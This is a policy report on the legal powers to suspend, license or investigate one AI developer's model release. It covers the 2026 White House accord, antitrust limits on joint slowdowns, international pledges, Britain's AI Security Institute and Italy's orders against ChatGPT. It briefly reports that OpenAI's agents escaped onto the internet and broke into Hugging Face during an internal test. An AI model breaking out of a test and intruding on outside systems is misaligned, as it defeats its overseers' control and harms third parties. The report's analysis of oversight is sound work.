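# Regulators' Powers to Halt or Investigate a Single AI Developer's Release

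## What it means to stop one developer's release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Several US bills set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. The company that trains a model, called its developer, also decides whether to release it, which means making it available to people outside the company. Lawmakers, researchers and developers disagree about whether a supervisor, a public body that oversees developers, should be able to overrule that decision. The supervisor's strongest power would be a suspension order, which would legally require one named developer to halt, restrict or withdraw a model. The main alternative is a joint commitment, a promise that several developers make together without statutory backing, such as the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026.

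Few laws give a regulator the power to stop one developer's release. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reviewed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found a binding stop requirement in seven. Even that count is generous, because a provision could qualify just by requiring a private company to switch something off. Only one of the binding provisions, Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, applies to general-purpose models themselves rather than the products and services built on them. When the United States government wanted to prevent foreign access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used an export-control directive.

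### From training to published weights

What a suspension order can achieve depends on what stage the model has reached. During training, which can take several months, the developer's computers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. If a regulator halted the work at this point, the model would not have reached the public unless someone had stolen it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early white paper by two dozen researchers, gave the risk of theft as one reason for oversight to begin before release.

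The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff use the model. Some models may never go further. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to make money on the financial markets. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also belongs to this stage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out onto the open internet during an internal test. A power that covered only release would not have applied to that test.

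Many developers then give limited access to a chosen group. Anthropic supplied Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, while the public got Fable 5, the same model behind filters that passed risky requests to a weaker model. At this stage, a supervisor can freeze or shorten the list of users. The White House did roughly that in spring 2026, when it refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic complied. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, in the newsletter thezvi, doubted that the White House had any legal say in the decision.

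After general release, people reach the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send it requests. The weights stay on servers under the developer's control, so the developer can still switch the model off for everyone. An abrupt shutdown can cause harm once other services depend on the model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

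Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and no order can bring it back. Weights can also become public unintentionally. Anderljung and colleagues recount that in February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of LLaMA, a language model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. A court can order a website to take down its copy, but copies on private machines remain. An order against a model with published weights therefore has to come before release to do most of its good.

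### Four tools

A regulator might investigate a developer, order a suspension, require approval before release, or fine the developer afterwards. These powers work quite differently, but people tend to conflate them in public debate.

An investigation lets the supervisor demand information, inspect sites and require audits. It doesn't stop a release by itself, but the other three tools are close to useless without its findings.

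Aviation has the best-known suspension orders. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration on 13 March, before anyone had established the cause. The American order had no end date, and the agency lifted it in November 2020 after specifying the repairs every aircraft needed before flying again. Perez treats this as the pattern for a good stop: a halt, an investigation, a repair, a check on the repair and a conditional return. AI law has no counterpart to the later steps.

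Pre-release approval, also called licensing, bars the release of a model until a supervisor or a licensed body has approved it, whereas a suspension power allows the release unless the supervisor acts. Anderljung and colleagues described two versions of licensing. A licence to deploy would resemble the approval of a new drug. A licence to develop would apply earlier, like the permits that American law requires for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. They thought either one justified only for the highest-risk activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate.

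ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's brief for American lawmakers, is much more sweeping. It proposes separate licences for training any model above 10^25 operations, for large data centres, and for applications built on a licensed model. The training threshold is a tenth of the figure in several bills. A bipartisan panel of commissioners would lead the regulator, and a separate board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. One statute can therefore provide for both approval and suspension. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wants both. Turan's *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (2026) reports on an essay in which he compared frontier models to aeroplanes and wrote that the release of a model that fails its safety tests "should be blocked or reversed".

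The threat of fines and damages gives developers a reason to be careful. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek damages from a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to mass casualties or to more than $500 million in losses. But a developer pays damages only after the harm has happened, and the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay.

Approval and suspension differ mainly in whose releases are delayed. An approval rule makes every release wait, including the harmless ones. A suspension power leaves harmless releases alone, but it requires the supervisor to find out about a dangerous one in time.

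### The model or the company

Most frontier AI bills determine coverage by a property of the model, usually the computing power used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider training compute a poor and worsening proxy for danger. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It answered hard questions better because it used more computing power on each answer, which a training threshold does not count. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Training compute is also hard to measure. For example, if a training run crashes and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, it is unclear whether the repeated work counts twice.

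The paper proposes regulating the company instead of its models. A sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. Perhaps five to ten firms in the United States build frontier systems, so legislators can track the firms more easily than their models. Company-level rules also cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as a foreign government stealing a valuable algorithm, an insider sabotaging the safety systems, or staff combining a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological threats with a weaker model that has some.

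The paper itself raises two objections. The first is that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, though banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and with so few firms the trick would be easy to spot. The second is that a rule about large spenders will miss dangerous capabilities if they spread to cheap models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

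Under these powers, an investigation is better aimed at the company, because the fault may lie in careless security or a skipped test. A suspension order still has to name what it halts, which again raises the problem of definition. A developer could train a suspended model a little further and offer it under a new name. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what counts as a new model in connection with disclosure duties, but the question matters more when a company is trying to get around an order.

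### The case for a power over one developer

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues judged self-regulation "unlikely to provide sufficient protection" against the risks of frontier models, though they thought licensing could be an excessive burden on the models of the time. Some of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Anderljung, Schuett and Trager accepted in *Frontier AI Regulation*, their short summary of the paper, that this was a healthy reason for suspicion. Since then a leading developer, Anthropic, has begun asking for a legal power to stop releases, and much of the argument is now about the terms of that power. By October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would let a federal judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* It also wanted California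 to be able to go to court, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*.

The simplest reason to target one developer is that the danger may lie in one model, in which case an industry-wide halt would also stop a great deal of harmless work. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended all deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department promptly issued a second moratorium to the same effect, so the ruling changed little in practice. The court's reasoning still favours an order against one company, based on evidence about that company.

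Joint commitments apply only to the developers that sign them. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which has no provision on halting a system. A developer outside that group could release a model that alarmed all six signatories without breaking any commitment.

A developer that holds back a model on its own falls behind rivals that do not. Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy sets out three scenarios about its competitors and, according to Perez, commits the company to delaying development and release as needed in two of them. A suspension order makes that decision for the developer, but the suspended company still falls behind. The argument from competition therefore supports a standing power that applies the same test to every developer, and gives little support to a one-off order against one of them.

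Perez also finds that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of 1,213 reported AI incidents. Where a stop was possible but absent, legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. These figures are weaker evidence for powers over frontier models than they appear, because most of the incidents involved deepfakes, misinformation and similar harms, which the coding rules largely classed as legal gaps, and because the missing element among autonomous systems was usually technical.

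### The case against

Supervisors know less about a model than the people who built it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to keep relying on large developers to understand the risks, and Anderljung and colleagues feared that a regulator that knew too little would end up serving the industry. A power to stop releases could widen this gap, because a developer that might be barred from releasing a model after a bad test result has a reason not to run the test. One remedy is to make testing compulsory and assign it to independent evaluators, outside organisations that test models or audit a developer's safety practices. Perez would give these evaluators and the supervisor an enforceable right to the evidence. The evaluators also need enough time with the model, or their reports will give false reassurance.

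A mistaken order does economic damage that can continue after the order ends. During and after the drilling moratorium, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and deepwater permits fell by about 71 per cent. Two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Halting a frontier model's release also delays defenders, because a model that finds holes in software is useful to engineers patching them as well as to attackers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think wide access to frontier models may be part of any adequate defence. When the White House refused to widen access to Mythos, the firms on the waiting list were potential defenders.

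The strongest objection is that a government could use this power to punish a company. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published in October 2026 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the American executive can already pull a model from the market without publishing its reasons, meeting a threshold or offering an appeal. A president could use that freedom against a company whose model he considers "too woke". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had made a similar complaint about the Fable 5 order in June, saying it was hard for outsiders to tell whether the order was motivated by fear of the model or dislike of Anthropic. But the article accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight.

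Both complaints are about power without rules. Published thresholds, written reasons and court review would address much of both, though no statute can guarantee that an official acts in good faith. Declining to legislate does not protect developers, because the events of 2026 showed that a government without a statutory power to stop a release will improvise one.

### Six questions and a test case

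Perez analyses any power to stop a technology by asking what it is possible to stop, who may do it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. For a power over one AI developer, the length of the order and the route of appeal matter just as much. That makes six questions for anyone who drafts or judges such a law:

1. Who decides? An agency can move faster than a court, and a president may find it easier to lean on.
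2. What triggers the power? Many proposals use a catastrophic-risk threshold, often more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. What evidence does the decision-maker need? It could be one tester's report, the developer's own results or harm that has already happened.
4. What does the order cover? Some powers reach internal use and training; others begin at release.
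5. How long does it last? A provisional order takes effect before full findings or a hearing and lapses unless somebody confirms it. Other orders run until the developer proves a repair.
6. Who reviews it, and does the model stay offline in the meantime?

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a frontier model in three days, and an outside tester reports that users can bypass the safeguards that stop the model from helping with biological weapons. The developer disagrees, perhaps arguing, as Anthropic did in June 2026, that the bypass is narrow and that other public models can do as much. Nobody has been harmed, and the tester may be wrong.

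A regulator could impose a fine only after an attack, and an investigation would barely have started by the release date. Under an approval rule, the developer can't release the model while the two sides argue, even if the argument takes months and the developer turns out to be right. Under a suspension power, the release goes ahead on the third day unless the tester has persuaded someone with authority to stop it, on the strength of one disputed report. A supervisor that decides a week late can still cut off further use if the developer offers the model through an API, but not if the developer has published the weights.

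## The White House accord and other joint commitments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord a stopgap because Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse.

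### Four layers of control

Under the accord, every company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits. First, internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the possibility that a model will hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator separately assesses the same things. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

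An analysis in the National Law Review points out that banks and listed companies already work in much this way. The accord also applies at an earlier stage than a power over releases would. If OpenAI had had effective controls of this kind in July 2026, they should have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

But no agency supervises the accord, a breach carries no penalty, and no public body certifies that a company has complied. The company chooses and pays its own auditor. The accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors, prescribes no testing method, and does not require anyone to publish the results. The board committee must ensure that the company remedies any serious problem an auditor reports, but the accord does not specify how or by when, so a company could release the model first and repair it later without clearly breaching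 the accord.

The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when members of Trump's AI task force met the signatories. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, by which date the companies also "will aim to" have had a board committee review their compliance. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes these deadlines as binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. "Will aim to" is hard to reconcile with "binding". Still, a deadline makes a broken promise easier to spot, which could matter to the one enforcement route that commentators have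 suggested.

### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law, including section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a piece for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) raises the possibility that the FTC could use section 5 against a company that broke its commitments. The FTC has for years brought similar deception cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

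Under a 1983 policy statement, the Commission would have to show that the company made a claim, left something out or engaged in a practice that was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The claim, omission or practice would also have to be material, which roughly means likely to affect what the consumer chose to do. National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* adds that half-truths and implied claims can count, and that the Commission can win even if only a significant minority of consumers are misled. The Commission does not need to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

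The Commission would have a fairly easy case if a developer announced that an independent auditor had checked its controls when no auditor had visited. The case would be much harder if the developer had hired a friendly auditor and given it two days, because the accord does not define "robust" or "independent" and the Commission would struggle to prove that either word was false. Materiality is also a problem. A hospital that bought access to a model because of the developer's safety claims could say that the claims affected its choice. But deception law protects people as customers, and most of the people whom a biological weapon would endanger have never bought anything from the developer.

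Brinsa's blog post *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to everything developers publish about safety, including system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Brinsa, a commentator, was writing about the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. On this view, the accord matters less than companies' more specific statements about particular models. That seems right, because specific statements are easier to disprove.

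If the Commission succeeds, it usually obtains an order to stop the deceptive practice, often through a settlement with reporting duties that can last twenty years. It generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but the company can face fines if it later violates the order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Commission could not recover consumers' money through its power to seek injunctions.

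The Commission can ask a court for an injunction against a company that is about to break the law. But the unlawful act is the misleading claim, and releasing a dangerous model is not in itself deceptive. A developer that misleadingly described its model as "independently audited" could normally comply by deleting that claim from its website, and then release the model on schedule.

It is also uncertain how willing the FTC would be to act. When reporters asked Trump about AI misuse after the signing, he said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it, and Duball noted that he left out the FTC. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders that might unduly burden innovation. However, the FTC still pursues companies that make false claims about their AI products, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look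 At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, and a false claim about an audit would fit that policy. The threat of such cases also gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but meetings between competitors can break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, such as agreements to reduce output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement among developers to slow development could look like an agreement to reduce output. A single developer may delay its own model for as long as it likes, because the problem arises only when companies act together.

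Amodei wanted this risk removed. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects some joint research, but Holland & Knight doubt that it is enough for an agreement on pace. Developers also had little official guidance. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, but had not issued one when the newsletter aicentral published *The “Safety” Cartel*.

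Antitrust officials from both parties were unsympathetic to the request for a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would help large companies keep newcomers out. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported a similar complaint from Aidan Gomez, whose company, Cohere, is one of the smaller developers. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, thought an exemption unnecessary because the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern.

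The best precedent for these commitments is a 2014 joint statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department explained that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds the comparison persuasive for model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. Recent talks between developers support this view. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relied on Bloomberg.

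The comparison is much weaker for release dates. The 2014 statement covered threat signatures and similar data, as distinct from sensitive information about prices, output or strategy. A model's release date and capabilities are matters of output and strategy. Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat an agreement on them, and Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports the views of several specialists. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers made their position hard to defend by the way they presented it, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output and only later at its motive. He thinks they should have proposed joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Antitrust Division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe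 increases output in the long run and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints would protect it. That doctrine allows a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a larger, legitimate collaboration.

The main difficulty for Lawrence's view is *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a Supreme Court case about an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association defended the ban by arguing that cheap engineering is unsafe, but the Court refused to weigh safety against the loss of competition. One anonymous expert in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, thinks the case may rule out such a trade-off for AI as well. Most of the other contributors were less worried. They opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies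 in advance whether it would challenge their plan. Such guidance limits only the agency that issues it, so a private plaintiff could still sue, as Mondaq notes.

Joint standards carry a different antitrust risk, which the debate about slowing down has partly obscured. The European Commission fined a group of carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhaust technology, they agreed not to do better than the law required. If the accord's signatories agree on a safety standard, each must remain free to exceed it.

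In Congress, senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg reported in September that the proposal had been added to the annual defence bill. Companies probably need the least help with this kind of sharing. The exemption would not cover the harder problem of agreeing that a developer should hold back a particular model. Such an agreement would be the closest substitute for a suspension order, but it would also alarm antitrust lawyers the most, especially if the model belonged to a company outside the group. A statutory power largely avoids this difficulty, because a developer that simply obeys a public order has made no agreement with its rivals.

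### Seoul, Paris and Dumfries House

Developers had made joint promises before the accord, and one earlier set included a stronger commitment to stop. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay within them and decide in advance what to do if a model exceeded them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

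The weakness was that each company wrote its own thresholds, judged its own models against them, and could later change them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that when so much depends on one company's revision of its own rules, it is "a giant flashing sign" of the need for regulation.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. President Macron of France brought together about fifty participants, some of them by video. The developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to strengthen internal oversight. Governments, developers and researchers also agreed to work towards a common evaluation framework and to publish non-sensitive results in a public repository.

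News reports differ on what the signatories promised about shutdowns. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, describes a commitment to shut systems down when things go wrong. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), which also draws on the French presidency's announcement, describe a promise to establish mechanisms for interrupting a model's operation. The second version is considerably weaker, because a company could keep that promise by building an off switch and never using it. Two of the signatories, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, also publish the weights of some of their models, and no off switch would work on those models.

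The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the call. So did ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces the list of signatories that the Canadian prime minister's office released. Of the six companies behind the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear on it. Britain and Japan are also missing, although their prime ministers took part in the meeting. The call remains open to new signatories.

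The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. The part most likely to have legal effects is the governments' promise to clarify who is liable when a model causes large-scale harm, including across borders, and to give whistleblowers confidential ways to report systemic risks. Neither measure would stop a release, though a whistleblower might be the first to tell a supervisor that one should be stopped.

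The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are the most general of these texts. King Charles had invited AI companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit conference body concerned with British and American relations, drafted the ten principles. Signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They promised models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control. Other principles cover prudence, fairness, dignity and the environment. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. A tester who thought a model too dangerous to release could cite them, but the developer could reply that it considered the model safe by design.

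### Britain's testers without a power to stop

Britain has gone further than most countries in finding out what frontier models can do. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests them with their developers' agreement. By 2024, the government had allocated £400 million to the institute until the end of the decade, compared with £10 million to build up the AI skills of existing regulators. But AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and if it finds something dangerous, it can only advise the developer and warn ministers. By December 2026, Britain still had no statute for stopping a model's release.

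Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That September, the government was reportedly drafting a bill to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into a separate public body. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, academia and civil society, supported a statutory footing for AISI but opposed making it a regulator. Developers cooperate with the institute partly because they trust it as a technical body, and they might show it less if it could punish them for what it found.

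Ritchie was still calling for the promised law in 2026, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. He wants a new regulator to enforce requirements like the Seoul commitments, including compulsory testing before deployment. To address the worry about trust, he would keep AISI and the regulator separate, with strict limits on what they could tell each other. He argues that financial regulation solved a similar problem decades ago. He also doubts that voluntary testing will last. Developers now get a useful free service from AISI, but as models become more dangerous, a developer that released a model despite a warning from the institute could face a negligence claim, so it might prefer not to ask for testing.

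Ritchie is more convincing on the need for a regulator. The 2024 paper relied partly on a judgement that frontier models posed only limited risks to security at the time, but by 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. However, his separation of the two bodies would prevent the regulator from seeing AISI's test results, which may be the best evidence that a release is dangerous. The regulator would then have to repeat the tests or act without the results. A workable law would probably need an exception for imminent and severe danger, though this would restore some of the developers' reluctance to share information.

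Any British order would also have limited effect, because the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese. A regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it could not stop somebody abroad from using the model to design a virus that later reached Britain. Ritchie accepts this for the worst global risks. He thinks domestic rules would still deal with more local harms, such as a model that has sexual conversations with children, and would strengthen Britain's position in negotiations. Andy Burnham, now prime minister, has lately stressed international efforts. He offered AISI's expertise at the Paris meeting and called for global cooperation at the end of November.

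### The defence of voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments have the advantage of speed. The companies signed the White House accord 17 days after Amodei's essay appeared, whereas Congress had passed no comparable law in several years of discussion. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had already made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete.

The argument that voluntary commitments are more flexible than statutes is less convincing. The National Law Review analysis suggests that a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests will age better than detailed technical rules. That is plausible, but it supports writing general rules, and a statute can be as general as a promise. The signatories seem to recognise this, since the accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Zuckerberg called the accord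 a start.

He has also argued that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because nobody will buy a dangerous product. This incentive works reasonably well when the product endangers the buyer, but badly when the buyer wants to use it to harm others, such as by making a weapon, and the victims have no commercial relationship with the developer.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, dismissed the accord in October and called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). It is too early to call this agreement a failure, since its first deadline is at the end of December. The accord could still do some good if the companies hire capable auditors and give them proper access, because a future supervisor would need people with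 that experience. But even if the companies complied fully, the developer would still make the final decision on a release.

### A disputed report three days before release

The developer in the hypothetical case is three days from release and disputes the outside tester's report of a bypass. Suppose it has signed all of these commitments.

If the tester is the developer's auditor under the accord, the report goes to the board committee, provided the developer has set one up. The committee must ensure that the developer fixes any problem, but the developer denies that there is a serious one, and the accord names nobody to settle the dispute. A tester without a contract has no right to take its findings to the committee. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer would compare the risk with a threshold it wrote itself, and it has already concluded that the bypass is narrow. The Paris Call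 would give the developer an off switch to use after the release.

AISI could repeat the test if the developer let it, and could then advise a delay. Rival developers could probably exchange details of the bypass without much legal risk, and might find the same flaw in their own models. They would need to consult their antitrust lawyers before jointly pressing the developer to postpone. The FTC could investigate if the developer advertised its safeguards as secure despite knowing about the report, but the developer could avoid an investigation by softening the advertisement.

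A cautious board might well postpone the release anyway. If it doesn't, the model comes out on the third day, and the tester's remaining option is to go to the press.

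## Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Press coverage helped bring about at least one suspension. In March 2023, after news reports about ChatGPT and a leak of its users' data, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew the chatbot from the country. The Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. Both times it acted within days against a foreign company that had made no commitments to it. Because it was enforcing privacy law, it did not have to decide whether either company's model was dangerous.

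### How a privacy law can stop a chatbot

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, applies to companies anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU, even for free. It regulates the "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting, storing and using it. A developer processes personal data when it trains a model on web pages about real people, and when a user logs in and types a question.

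Article 58 of the GDPR allows the national authorities that enforce it to demand information from a company and order it to change its practices. Under Article 58(2)(f), they can also impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". A chatbot can't answer Italian users without processing their data, so banning that processing amounts to banning the service.

The Garante used this power before it had finished investigating. Its board normally takes such decisions, but in an emergency the president can act alone, and his order lapses unless the board ratifies it within thirty days. An order takes effect on the day the company receives it. The company can challenge it in the ordinary courts within thirty days, or sixty if it is based abroad. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and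 Italian law also provides for up to two years in prison.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Pasquale Stanzione, the Garante's president, issued the first order on 30 March 2023, ten days after the leak. The Garante (2023) gave four main grounds. OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13. The leak was not among the grounds, but Liguori and Foco (2023) explain in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* that it helped prompt the inquiry, which the Garante opened on its own initiative.

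The Garante could establish much of this from outside the company. Anyone who opened ChatGPT could see that it did not check users' ages. Evidence that a model can help with a biological weapon is much harder to get, because somebody has to test the model and experts have to judge its answers.

OpenAI complied immediately. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder (2023). Security Affairs' *Italy’s Data Protection Authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* reported that OpenAI told Italian users it believed ChatGPT complied with the GDPR, and that it refunded those who had bought a subscription in March.

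On 3 April, OpenAI asked for a meeting. Its executives spoke to the board by video on 5 April, and over the next two days the company asked the Garante in writing to lift the order. The board ratified the order on 8 April. Three days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. These included a public notice about training data, tools that let people object to the use of their data and correct or erase false information, and a screen that asked users their age. OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign in the Italian media and until 31 May to submit a plan for more reliable age checks.

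ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The process came close to Perez's pattern for a good stop, although the Garante seems to have done little to check the repairs. Its statement, quoted by ANSA (2023), relied on a note from OpenAI describing the company's own changes. Once the service was back, the Garante also had less leverage over the remaining conditions. It later accused OpenAI of never running the information campaign. The Garante had reserved the right to take further urgent measures, but it fined the company for this failure instead.

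### A fine that the court annulled

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and published on 20 December. It also ordered a new six-month information campaign, according to Chiara (2025). It found that OpenAI had not run the earlier campaign, had not reported the leak to it, had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had explained too little to the public and had not checked users' ages. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and promised to appeal (AP, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The court annulled the decision a year later.

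The court did so because it thought the wrong country's authority had made the decision. The GDPR has a "one-stop shop" for cross-border cases, under which the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment takes the lead. When the Garante issued its first order, OpenAI had no lead authority, so each national authority could act on its own territory. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days earlier, but the Irish authority did not formally recognise it as the company's EU establishment until 15 February 2024.

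According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante should then have passed the whole case to Ireland. The Garante had sent Ireland its files on continuing violations, but argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI had completed before February 2024. The judge rejected this distinction, partly because an authority would have to decide whether a violation was continuing or completed before knowing whether it had jurisdiction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities. Under that opinion, a case can move from one authority to another until there is a final decision.

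The court therefore never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed in an analysis reported by PPC Land (2026). The urgent order had led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month, whereas three years of formal proceedings produced no finding that survived. This should worry developers as well as regulators. An urgent order can achieve most of its effect before any judge has reviewed the grounds for it. OpenAI could have challenged the order in 2023, but it would have had no Italian users while the case was in court, so it had a strong reason to negotiate even if it thought the order was wrong.

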